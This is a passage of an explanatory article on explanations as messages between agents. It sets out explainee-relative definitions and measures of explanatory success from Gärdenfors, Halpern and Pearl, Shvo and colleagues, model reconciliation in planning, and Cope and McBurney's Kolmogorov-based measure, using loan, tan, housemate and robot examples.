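# Explanation as communication between agents: definitions and measures of how well an explanation works for a particular explainee

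## What does it mean to treat explanation as communication between agents?

In everyday life, people give explanations to one another. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have built on this observation by treating an explanation as a message between agents, which can be people or software, and judging it by what it changes in the agent who receives it. Most of the recent work belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible, but the idea is older than that field.

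Suppose a bank's classifier, a program that sorts applications into approvals and refusals, refuses a woman a loan. When she asks why, the bank answers that the average age of her credit accounts is 73 months and would have to reach 80. (The figures come from a demonstration system in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), where account age was one of three shortfalls. Here it is the only one.) The answer is true, and she can act on it by opening no new accounts and applying again in seven months. An auditor asks why the same application failed because he wants to know whether account age works as a stand-in for the applicant's own age, leading the bank to turn away young people. The answer about 73 months doesn't help him. An engineer asks because refusals have jumped since last month. "The retrained model gives account age twice its former weight"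 would answer the engineer's question, but the applicant could do nothing with it, even though it would also be true.

Lending is a common example in the field. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) considers both a loan applicant and a loan officer who wants to check that the model's recommendations are justified. In the demonstration that *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes, a data scientist gets an interpretable model of the classifier's overall behaviour, the loan officer sees similar past customers and whether they repaid, and the applicant gets a justification of her own result. More generally, *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) replaces the question of whether a system is interpretable with the question of whom it is interpretable to. A person's role is still only a rough guide to what explanation they need, since two applicants can differ a lot in what they already know about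 credit.

### The parties and the message

The terms here follow Cope and McBurney (2021), *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*. The explainer is the agent that gives the explanation, the explainee is the agent that receives it, and the explanandum is the fact, event or behaviour that needs explaining. Other writers call the explainer the "speaker" or "explanator", and the explainee the "listener", "user" or "addressee". In the loan case, the explanandum is the refusal, which stays the same while the explainee changes. The explainer can be the classifier, a second program or a bank employee. In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues imagine an employee who has to tell a customer why his profile is inadequate, relying on software that the employee may not understand either.

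Explaining a system to someone is different from building a system that people can understand. Cope and McBurney take this distinction from Miller (2018), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation. Building an understandable system, for example by making a classifier simple enough to inspect, is usually called interpretability. Cope and McBurney see two problems with relying on interpretability alone. No formal procedure determines whether a representation of a system is interpretable, and a representation may be interpretable to some agents but opaque to others. For example, a bank could publish its whole scoring formula, which an engineer would read easily, and an applicant would still not understand the bank's decision.

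Cope and McBurney define an explanation as any sequence of observations that leaves the explainee understanding the explanandum better than before, so a diagram or an interactive display can qualify as well as a sentence. Omicini, in *Not just for humans*, defines it as the explainer's act alone. The explainer re-represents something, for example by drawing a curve first given as an equation, and this neither requires nor ensures that anyone understands. His example is textbooks, which contain explanations addressed to nobody in particular. The definitions differ on whether a failed attempt to explain still counts as an explanation, but this matters little for measuring success, which requires examining the explainee under either definition. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, similarly separates giving an account from reading it, and treats whether the recipient understands as an empirical question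 that making information visible does not answer.

The explainee may itself be a machine. Omicini imagines a legal decision-support system in which some agents are neural networks trained on case databases and others reason by logic over a formal version of the law. These agents have to make their reasoning intelligible to one another before they can put a joint proposal to a human decision-maker. Ciatto and colleagues allow either party to be software, a person or a mixed group, and they define interpretability relative to an agent. I_A(X) is the interpretability of an object X to agent A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Explaining means producing from X a new object X′ such that I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for some agent A, though X′ may not be more interpretable than X to another agent B. The definition needs only the ordering of these values, and Ciatto and colleagues do not claim that the values can be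 observed directly in an agent's mind.

### Belief and payoff in a small example

Most of the formal definitions rest on two ideas from probability and decision theory, which the example of the refused applicant illustrates. Suppose she is sure that the bank refused her for exactly one of three reasons: her card debt, a late payment, or the age of her accounts. Her prior belief is the probability she gives to each reason before the bank tells her anything. She can pay down the card, contest the late payment, or wait seven months, but she can do only one of these before she reapplies. The step that addresses the actual reason is worth 100 to her, and the others are worth nothing.

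| | Prior belief | After "your card debt was within limits" | After "your accounts are too young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Late payment | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Young accounts | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Best step | pay down the card | contest the record | wait seven months |
| Expected payoff of that step | 50 | 60 | 100 |

She updates her belief by eliminating the situations the message rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. For every situation s that the message m leaves open, P(s | m) = P(s) / P(m). The first message leaves open situations with a total probability of 50%, so the probability of the late payment rises from 30% to 30/50, or 60%. The expected payoff of an action a is the sum over s of P(s) × u(a, s), where P(s) is how probable she thinks situation s is and u(a, s) is the payoff of a in that situation.

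The true obstacle is the age of the accounts. The message about card debt is accurate, and it doubles the probability she assigns to the true obstacle. It also raises her expected payoff from 50 to 60, which makes her more hopeful. Yet she then contests a late payment that never mattered, and the bank refuses her again, so her improved beliefs did not lead to a better result.

She can also work out in advance what an answer would be worth. If the bank will tell her whether card debt was the obstacle, she expects a yes half the time, followed by a payoff of 100, and a no half the time, followed by an expected payoff of 60. The average is 80, compared with 50 without the answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call such a difference (here 30) the value of information. They also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing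 to the expected payoff of an ideally rational agent that already has both and knows how they relate statistically to the thing it has to decide about. The explanation contains no information that such an agent lacks. Explanations can therefore help only agents who lack some of this information or cannot extract all of it from what they have. Their value depends on the explainee's limits, which a definition that leaves out the explainee cannot account for.

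### Three places to look for success

One can look for an explanation's effect in what the explainee believes, can predict, or can do.

Belief is the most direct of these and the hardest to observe. The explainee starts with an epistemic state, which is everything they believe or consider possible, and the explanation succeeds if it changes that state in the right direction. Cope and McBurney try to quantify this change with ξ, their measure of explanatory effectiveness. Asking people whether they now understand is easier but seems a poor substitute. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found that users' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate the model's behavior.

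The second thing to check is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how accurately an explainee can predict a system's outputs when given the system's explanations. A score measured only with explanations doesn't show how much they helped, because the explainee might have guessed some outputs without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses a two-phase test to see whether people, or language models acting as judges, predict better after seeing the explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses a counterfactual version of the test, in which the explainee predicts outputs for inputs that differ from the one explained. For example, an applicant who has understood the rule about account age should be able to predict what the classifier would decide about her brother's application.

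The third place is the explainee's decisions. The researcher specifies a decision problem, which is a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each possible state of the world, and tests whether people choose better with the explanation than without it. Guo and colleagues take this approach, as do Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, which ties the value of an answer to the explainee's uses for it. The right test depends on why the explainee asked. The applicant would pass this one if she waited her seven months, even if she could not predict the outcome of anyone else's application, while the auditor might predict every refusal correctly without knowing what to do about them.

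Much of the field has instead measured properties of the message, such as its length. The most common is probably faithfulness, which means that the explanation matches how the system reached its output. Guo and colleagues object that such properties are only weakly tied to the purposes explanations serve. Faithfulness still matters, because an applicant who gets a fluent but false account of her refusal may wait seven months for nothing. But a printout of every weight in the classifier is as faithful as an explanation can be, and she could not use any of it. In practice, the distinction between properties of the message and its effects on a recipient is less clear. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* points out that researchers usually test faithfulness by training a black-box model to predict the system's outputs from its explanations. This makes simulatability the special case where the predictor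 has to be human, so an explanation that passes with the trained model can still fail with people.

### Where the idea comes from, and the case against it

Many of the rules for a good message come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation work towards a shared purpose and fit their contributions to it. Miller lists the four kinds of maxim that Grice drew from this cooperative principle. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), say as much as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). The psychologist Denis Hilton applied the maxims to explanation. He distinguished finding the cause of an event from presenting it to someone, and treated the presenting as conversation, in which the explainer should leave out causes that the explainee already knows. For example,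 a bank writing to an applicant should not begin by saying that it uses a computer, because the applicant already knows that.

Philosophers of science had meanwhile begun to treat explanations as answers to questions. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a "why" question implies a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else, and a good answer to one question does not answer the other. Three years later, Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining and made the quality of an explanation depend on both explainer and audience. Miller surveyed over 250 publications and brought much of this work to computer scientists, complaining that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He reports that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect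 one or two selected causes rather than the complete set, and are unsatisfied by statistical generalisations without an underlying cause. He also reports that explainers fit what they say to what they think the explainee believes.

Software engineers now include the audience in their definitions of explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding an explanandum, in a context and with a goal. An earlier definition that the paper builds on required the information to *make* any representative of the group understand, which few real explanations could do. The new definition is easier to satisfy but does not specify how large the contribution must be. And because the representative has only the background knowledge typical of the group, the definition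 does not distinguish an applicant who knows the age of her accounts from one who does not.

Many philosophers think an account of explanation should start with the facts that explain an event, rather than with how people communicate them. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), takes an explanation to be "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered". People convey some of those facts when they talk to each other, and he thinks philosophers should study the conventions of such talk only to correct for the distortion they introduce, as astronomers study the atmosphere. Carl Craver calls such matters "downstream". David Lewis held that each event has one whole explanation, the complete truth about its causal history, and that the explanations people actually give are excerpts from it. On this view, the applicant, the auditor and the engineer pose no puzzle, because they asked different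 questions about one causal history and the answer to each question does not depend on who hears it.

Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, resists even that. Her example is the vampire bat, which shares blood with roost-mates that failed to feed. Two biologists can ask the same question, why the bats share selectively instead of not sharing at all, and still need different answers. One wants to know what selective advantage sharing gives, and the other how the habit passes from one generation to the next. She argues that combining the two answers would serve both biologists worse and would mislead them by suggesting that the advantage depends on the details of inheritance. A defender of Strevens can reply that the biologists are asking two different questions in the same words. Potochnik denies this, because the two are curious about the factors behind the trait and not the trait itself,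 but the point is hard to settle without first agreeing on what makes two questions the same.

Researchers can study explanatory success without that agreement. Hochstein notes the suggestion that "explanation" is ambiguous, and that Craver distinguishes a communicative act, a text, a cognitive act and an objective structure. If so, the communicative act can have its own theory. Even if Strevens is right about the objective structure, the bank still has to choose which part of it to tell the applicant, and whether that choice worked depends on its effect on her. But someone can say that her beliefs moved towards the truth only if they already know that the age of her accounts caused the refusal and her card debt did not.

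## When does a statement explain a fact to someone with particular beliefs?

The simplest definitions of a successful explanation are tests that a statement either passes or fails. Each test depends on the statement, the fact to be explained and the explainee's epistemic state, so the same statement can pass for one person and fail for another. Depending on the definition, the statement must make the fact less surprising to the explainee, teach them its cause, or lead them to accept something they did not believe before.

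### Making a fact less surprising

Alice comes back from a work trip, and a friend asks why she is so tanned. She answers, "I was just in Rome!" Harding and colleagues use this case, a variant of one by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, to show how much the quality of an explanation depends on what the explainee already believes. The friend can work out that Rome was sunny and that Alice spent time outdoors. If he knew that it had rained there all week, her answer would leave him as puzzled as before. It would also be a poor answer if he already knew about the trip.

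Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that nobody can tell whether one sentence explains another by looking at the two sentences alone. They also need to know the "knowledge situation", his term for the epistemic state. His main criterion is that the explanation must raise the explanandum's "belief value", roughly its probability, in a non-trivial way. But the friend can see the tan, so he already gives it a probability of 1 and nothing can raise that. The comparison therefore has to use the beliefs he would hold if he didn't know about the tan. Write P for his current probabilities and P⁻ for those earlier ones. As Halpern and Pearl (2008) restate the criterion in *Causes and Explanations*, a statement A explains a fact E when

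- P(E) = 1, so the explainee accepts the fact;
- 0 < P(A) < 1, so the explainee is unsure whether the statement is true;
- P⁻(E | A) > P⁻(E), so the statement would have made the fact more likely.

Suppose that, before seeing Alice, the friend gives a 20% chance that she has been in Rome, a 75% chance that Rome was sunny, and a 10% chance that she has been to a tanning salon. He treats these as independent and thinks she could have tanned only in a sunny Rome or in a salon. The probability that she is tanned is 23.5%, and it rises to 77.5% if she was in Rome, so her answer passes. If he knows that it rained in Rome, both probabilities are 10% and the answer fails. If he already knows that she was in Rome, the answer fails because P(A) is 1.

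A statement can raise the probability of a fact without explaining it. Harding and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. If an explainee knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but not that a cisgender man cannot get pregnant, hearing that he took them makes the outcome less surprising to her. The statement meets Gärdenfors's criterion but does not explain the outcome, because the man would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Halpern and Pearl make the same objection with the example of a falling barometer, which makes rain more likely without causing it.

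They also repeat a more technical objection from earlier work by Chajewska and Halpern. The fact to be explained can be joined to anything the friend is unsure of, such as whether Alice's flight was late. "You are tanned and your flight was late" raises the probability of the tan to 1, so by this criterion it explains the tan better than Rome does. Páez, in *Artificial explanations*, argues more broadly that Gärdenfors's account, like another from the theory of belief revision, conflicts both with how philosophers have understood explanation and with how scientists explain things.

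### Causes in a structural model

The usual remedy is to require that an explanation cite a cause. Halpern and Pearl do this with a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables. The exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and one complete setting of them is a context, written u. In the tan example, A is 1 if Alice was in Rome, B is 1 if Rome was sunny, C is 1 if she went to a salon, and E is 1 if she is tanned. The equation for E sets it to 1 when C is 1 or when A and B are both 1.

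Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If Alice was in sunny Rome and did not go to a salon, setting A to 0 changes E to 0, but setting E to 0 does not change A. Probabilities alone don't capture this asymmetry, which is also why the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round. Forcing the barometer reading up would not stop the rain, and taking away the man's pills would not make him pregnant, so neither the reading nor the pills explain those outcomes.

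Interventions give a simple test of whether one event caused another, which is whether the second would have happened without the first. The test goes wrong when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. If Alice went to sunny Rome and also to a salon, she would have tanned without the salon and she would have tanned without Rome, so by this test neither caused her tan. Halpern and Pearl get round the problem by allowing other variables to change during the test. In outline, X = x is an actual cause of φ in context u when X = x and φ are both true there, and some alternative value x′ and some setting w′ of other variables W satisfy

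- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and
- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′] φ.

Here M is the model, ⊨ means "makes true", and the square brackets contain the interventions. No smaller part of X = x may meet the condition on its own, and the full definition restricts the allowed settings of W. The salon now counts as a cause, because if we set A to 0, so that Alice never went to Rome, whether she tans depends entirely on whether she went to the salon.

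### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

An explainee may already know some of a fact's causes, so whether a cause explains the fact depends on what the explainee knows. Halpern and Pearl therefore represent the explainee's epistemic state as a set K of contexts that the explainee considers possible. The statement X = x explains φ relative to K when it meets four conditions.

| | In words | In symbols |
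|---|---|---|
| EX1 | The explainee takes the explanandum as established | (M, u) ⊨ φ for every u in K |
| EX2 | Wherever the statement is true, it is a sufficient cause of the explanandum | X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) for every u in K with (M, u) ⊨ X = x |
| EX3 | The statement has no superfluous parts | no proper subset of X satisfies EX2 |
| EX4 | The explainee does not know beforehand whether the statement is true | X = x is false in some u in K and true in another |

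A sufficient cause is an actual cause that may have irrelevant details attached, and EX3 removes those details. One of Halpern and Pearl's examples shows that a cause of a fact does not always explain it. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, which burns down. If either match was enough, naming one arsonist explains the fire. If the fire needed both matches, each arsonist is still a cause, but someone who thinks that arsonist might have dropped a match while lightning burned down the forest needs both names. If she knows that these two were the only possible source of a fire, she has already worked out that both did it, so naming them would not explain the fire to her.

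Alice's answer fails this test, even though it was the example of a good answer. Her friend considers it possible that she was in Rome, that it rained, and that she got her tan in a salon. In that context "I was in Rome" is true but not a cause, so it violates EX2. "I was in Rome and it was sunny" passes. So does "I went to a tanning salon", even if Alice never went to one, because the four conditions refer only to what the explainee considers possible. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can easily add a requirement that the explanation be true.

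Halpern and Pearl call answers like Alice's partial explanations and score them. They remove from K the contexts where X = x is true but is not a sufficient cause of φ, and call the remaining set K′. The goodness of the explanation is P(K′ | X = x), the probability that X = x is a sufficient cause of φ given that it is true. In their own version of the example, Victoria has been to the Canary Islands. If the explainee is 90% sure that it was sunny there, given her trip and her tan, the trip has a goodness of 0.9 as an explanation. They also define explanatory power as P⁻(K′ | X = x), which uses the explainee's beliefs from before learning of the tan. The friend's probabilities give the following figures.

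| Alice's answer | Probability, given the tan | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in Rome" | 66% | 97% | 75% |
| "I was in Rome and it was sunny" | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| "I went to a tanning salon" | 43% | 100% | 100% |

Gärdenfors's figure for the first answer was 77.5%, not 75%, because he would also count the chance that Alice was in a rainy Rome and tanned at a salon. Excluding such cases also gives the barometer, which scored well on Gärdenfors's measure, an explanatory power of 0.

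The best answer differs from column to column, and Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for combining the columns. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard object that a statement can have a goodness of 1 no matter how improbable it is, since the score is calculated as if the statement were true. A useless partial explanation can also score well. If someone thinks the forest might conceivably have burned in some other gas, "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation of the fire, though it has almost no explanatory power.

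Whether a statement counts as an explanation also depends on which variables the model names. Halpern and Pearl imagine a television that has sound but no picture. The explainee knows that a faulty picture tube would cause this, and also that the picture sometimes fails for reasons nobody understands. If those reasons are exogenous, the fault has no complete explanation. But if the modeller represents them with a variable, the new variable becomes an explanation. Halpern and Pearl suggest that people do this all the time, for example when doctors name a cluster of symptoms and then cite the name as the reason for them. It seems a serious weakness that someone can satisfy the definition by inventing a label.

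### Does an explanation have to be new?

EX4 fits the case of the friend who already knew about Rome, but it excludes some good answers. Suppose the refused loan applicant knows exactly how old her accounts are but doesn't know what the bank considers. The bank tells her, "because your accounts are only 73 months old." This answer fails EX4 because she already knew their age, but she learns from it that their age caused the refusal. Harding and colleagues make the same point with a man who can see that a burnt house had a thatched roof but doesn't know that thatch can cause a fire.

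Halpern and Pearl saw part of this problem. In an example they take from Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to be told about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes cancer. To cover both, they let the explainee be unsure about the causal model as well as the context, and they let an explanation be a pair (ψ, X = x), where ψ is causal information and X = x is a fact. But their general definition still applies EX4 to the fact. Read strictly, it rules out any explanation for someone who already knows about Johansson's job.

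A defender could reply that when the bank says "your accounts are only 73 months old", its real explanation is that the age of the accounts caused the refusal, which is new to the applicant. Harding and colleagues consider this reply and build the idea into their own theory, where "E because A" means that A was an actual cause of E. The idea also works for Alice's explanation, because when her friend hears "because I was in Rome", he can rule out the contexts where being in Rome didn't cause the tan and conclude that it was sunny. But if the explanation is the causal claim, Harding and colleagues see little need for EX3 and EX4, and they reject both, along with EX2.

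An explanation can work even when the explainee already knows the causal claim. In another of their examples, a man turns up late to meet two friends, Alice and Charlie, and finds Charlie cross with him. He knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that is another. He asks Alice, who has time to name only one cause, and she says, "because you were late." He can now infer that the birthday was not part of the reason, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had been. Harding and colleagues admit that the case is contrived, but it shows that EX4 puts the novelty requirement in the wrong place. All the good answers here let the explainee rule something out. That is a much weaker requirement than EX4, and many remarks that explain nothing would also meet it.

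### Bringing someone to believe the fact

Halpern and Pearl's explainee always knows the explanandum beforehand. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) allows for an explainee who doesn't believe it yet. In the paper's example, Mary, Bob and Tom share a house. While Tom was away, Mary and Bob found a hole in the roof. Before it could be repaired, it rained one night and the floor got wet. Bob sleeps in a windowless room and missed the rain. Tom came home that night and saw the rain, but nobody had told him about the hole. Mary knows all of this, and all three believe that rain and a hole together make the floor wet.

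| | Believes beforehand | What Mary tells him | Believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | hole in the roof, no rain, dry floor | "It rained last night" | wet floor |
| Tom | rain, no hole in the roof, dry floor | "There is a hole in the roof" | wet floor |

If Mary swapped the two messages, each man would hear something he already believed, and neither would conclude that the floor was wet. To explain the wet floor to both men, she could mention both the rain and the hole. If she told them only about the rain, Bob would understand but Tom would not. Shvo and colleagues suggest that parents might do something like this in front of a child.

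They define explanation through belief revision, the process by which an agent fits new information into its existing beliefs and drops whatever conflicts with it. A statement α explains β for agent i when

e ⊨ [α]ᵢ (Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥).

Here e holds the epistemic states of all the agents, [α]ᵢ means "after i revises by α", Bᵢβ means that i believes β, and ⊥ is a contradiction. In words, revising by α makes i believe β and leaves i's beliefs consistent. Shvo and colleagues don't specify what an epistemic state is made of, so it could be a set of formulas, a neural network or a human brain.

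Revision matters because an explanation may contradict what the explainee believes. Logicians had long used a simpler definition, in which α explains β if adding α to a theory leaves the theory consistent and lets one deduce β. Mary's explanation fails this definition because Bob believes that it did not rain, so adding "it rained" to his beliefs produces a contradiction. It meets the new definition because Bob gives up his old belief. Shvo and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs form a logical theory and the agent revises them by the standard rules, known as the AGM postulates, every statement that meets the older definition also meets theirs.

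Mary, however, can't see into Bob's head. Her choice of message depends on what she believes would explain the floor to him, and Shvo and colleagues call this a subjective explanation. In symbols, with Expl(j, α, β) short for "α explains β for agent j", it is e ⊨ Bᵢ Expl(j, α, β), where i is the explainer. They describe three ways for Mary to get Bob wrong:

- She forgets that he was there when they found the hole, so she tells him about the rain and the hole. This works, but she has said more than she needed to.
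- She confuses him with Tom and tells him only about the hole. He already knew about it and still thinks that the floor is dry.
- She assumes he knows that the floor is wet, and tells him nothing.

Mary's epistemic state is adequate with respect to Bob and the wet floor if, for every possible statement, she believes that it would explain the wet floor to Bob exactly when it would. Shvo and colleagues prove that if her state is adequate and she also knows which explanations Bob prefers, then the explanation she considers best for him is the best for him. The proof is short because the definition of adequacy already requires Mary to be right about every statement she could make. In practice, she only needs to be right about the one she chooses. In the first of her three mistakes, for example, her epistemic state is inadequate, but Bob still understands her.

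They also prove that if two agents hold the same beliefs, and would go on agreeing after any sequence of revisions, then whatever explains a fact to one explains it to the other. An explainer who matches her explainee in this way could find a good explanation by asking what would convince herself. Mary can't do this, because she knows about both the rain and the hole.

The definition also doesn't mention causes, which is a bigger problem than inaccurate explainers. If Mary tells Bob "the floor is wet" and he believes her, her statement counts as an explanation, since he now believes that the floor is wet and his beliefs are consistent. If Bob has already stepped in the puddle and asks her why it is there, "Tom is in the kitchen" counts too, because he still believes in the puddle after he hears it. Shvo and colleagues propose ways to rank explanations, such as by truthfulness, brevity and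 plausibility, but the remark about Tom could be true, short and plausible. Their definition is a better test of whether a message will get someone to accept a fact than of whether they will see why it is so.

### Correcting someone's picture of the task

Research on automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, has produced a stricter test. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a robot whose plan looks strange to the person watching it. Earlier planners justified their plans in terms of their own model of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a "soliloquy" because it ignores the possibility that the person has a different model. They instead define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model.

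A model here consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with their costs, effects and preconditions (what must be true before the robot can act). The robot has model M^R and the person has model M^H. The robot's lowest-cost plan in M^R, π*, puzzles the person because it either fails or looks wasteful in M^H. The robot explains the plan by correcting M^H. Each correction changes one item in M^H to match M^R, so the robot can't tell the person anything that is false in M^R. An explanation is complete if no plan has a lower cost than π* in the corrected model M̂. In symbols, C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂), where C(π*, M̂) is the cost of π* in M̂ and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in M̂.

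Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Its "tuck" action does both. The person thinks that Fetch can move in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm. To carry a block to another location, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. Suppose every action costs 1.

| The person's model | Cheapest plan in that model | Fetch's four-step plan in that model |
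|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | pick up, move, put down (cost 3) | works, but wastes a step |
| After "moving requires a tucked arm" | pick up, tuck, move, put down (cost 4) | optimal |
| After she later discovers that moving requires a lowered torso | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down (cost 5) | fails, because it has no crouch |

The single correction in the second row is a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. The third row shows that further true information can undo it. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest that no later correction can undo. For Fetch, this explanation is that tucking also lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. It omits the rule about the tucked arm because the plan remains optimal whether or not the person learns that rule.

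Chakraborti and colleagues tested how much shorter these explanations are than a full list of differences. They took standard planning problems and made the "person's" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's. In two of the three problem domains, the models differed in ten places, and one to three corrections were enough to make the plan optimal. In the third, they differed in five places, and a complete explanation needed four or five corrections, so it was little or no shorter than the full list. Finding the smallest set of corrections can also be slow. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

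No people took part in those tests, and the method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person is as good at finding optimal plans as the robot is. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for a robot that helps someone at home, because the person would have to spell out everything they believe. In that work, the robot uses a language model to predict where the two models differ, based on the person's question and the robot's own data. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It deals with systems that combine discrete choices with continuous change, where no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (October 2026) still describes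 the problem much as Chakraborti and colleagues did, as bringing the person's model closer to the robot's with minimal changes.

### Ranking explanations and recognising partial ones

A pass-or-fail test doesn't rank the explanations that pass. For Bob, "it rained last night" passes, and so does "it rained last night and the neighbours have a new car." To prefer the first, Shvo and colleagues have to add a separate ordering of explanations, just as Halpern and Pearl added probabilities and Chakraborti and colleagues counted corrections. These additions can still leave explanations tied. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that a task can have several smallest sets of corrections, and cites evidence that people value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

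Partial understanding is even harder to account for under Shvo and colleagues' definition. Suppose a fourth housemate knows about neither the rain nor the hole, and Mary tells her about the rain at breakfast and the hole at lunch. By this definition, only the news about the hole explained the wet floor. If Mary had told her in the opposite order, only the news about the rain would have explained it. Shvo and colleagues also define a weaker kind of success, in which the explainee stops believing that the fact is false, but this only adds a second threshold.

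Chakraborti and colleagues come closest to treating explanation as a matter of degree. Under their general definition, an explanation must narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest possible cost in the person's model, without having to close it. The size of that gap could serve as a score, but it measures how wasteful the plan looks to the person, not how much she understands. In the Fetch example, one correction about the tucked arm closes the gap completely. If the person then took the controls, she would see nothing wrong with tucking the arm, raising the torso again and driving off, which could tip the robot over.

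## Can a gain in understanding be written as a formula?

Cope and McBurney presented their measure of explanatory effectiveness, ξ, at a workshop in 2021 and put the paper online in 2023. ξ is how well the explainee understands the explanandum after the explanation minus how well they understood it before, so nearly all the difficulty lies in measuring understanding. ξ is a number between −1 and 1, so it can represent partial understanding, which the pass-or-fail tests could not, and it can rank any two explanations of the same fact.

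Cope and McBurney start from four ideas of what it is to understand something: feeling that you understand it, describing it concisely and accurately, using what you know about it to do things, and connecting it with other things you know. They accept that each idea has problems, but argue that someone who does all four surely understands. They turn the four ideas into numbers and multiply them.

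### Information as the length of a program

A million binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1 are easy to describe, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. The information that x holds about y is the number of bits that having x saves:

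I(x; y) = K(y) − K(y | x)

Suppose the shortest full description of the bank's refusal takes 1,000 bits, and someone with the applicant's file needs only 400 more bits to produce it. The file then holds 600 bits of information about the refusal. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) gives the same definition and adds that the refusal holds the same amount of information about the file, up to a logarithmic error.

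False beliefs can carry nearly as much information in this sense as true ones. Suppose the auditor believes that the bank approves exactly the people it actually refuses. A short program could reverse all his beliefs, so they hold nearly all the information about the bank's decisions. A measure of understanding therefore needs something more, such as a test of what the explainee can do.

### Dividing up what the explainee knows

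Cope and McBurney write p for the explanandum and z for the explainee's internal state, their version of the epistemic state. They distinguish four parts of z by how each relates to p and to the other phenomena on a list.

| Part of the internal state | Definition | What it might hold for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The smallest part with all the information in z about p | Her accounts are seven months too young; lenders prefer long credit histories |
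| Specific | The largest part with information about p and none about any other phenomenon on the list | Her accounts are seven months too young |
| Irrelevant | The largest part with no information about p | A bread recipe |
| Background | The largest part that shares no information with the specific part | Lenders prefer long credit histories; a bread recipe |

They call these parts partitions, but the parts overlap. The applicant's general knowledge of lenders belongs to both the relevant part and the background.

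It may also be impossible to separate the parts cleanly. *Information Distance* (2010) notes that two strings can have a lot of mutual information even though no third string captures what they have in common. If the applicant's internal state and the refusal are related in this way, the smallest part of her state that contains all her information about the refusal might also contain a good deal about other things.

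The first number, the compression factor c, compares the shortest program for the relevant part with the encoding that the explainee actually uses:

c = K(relevant part) / length of the explainee's encoding of the relevant part

c equals 1 when no shorter encoding exists. If one rule about account age explains forty refusals, an auditor who has memorised the refusals one by one has a low c.

The second number, integration or φ, compares the lengths of two of the explainee's encodings:

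φ = tanh(length of the relevant part / length of the specific part − 1)

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 as its input grows. If everything the applicant knows about the refusal applies only to the refusal, the relevant and specific parts are equally long and φ is 0. If the relevant part is 1.5 times as long as the specific part, φ is tanh(0.5), or about 0.46.

### Choosing fair tests with AIXI

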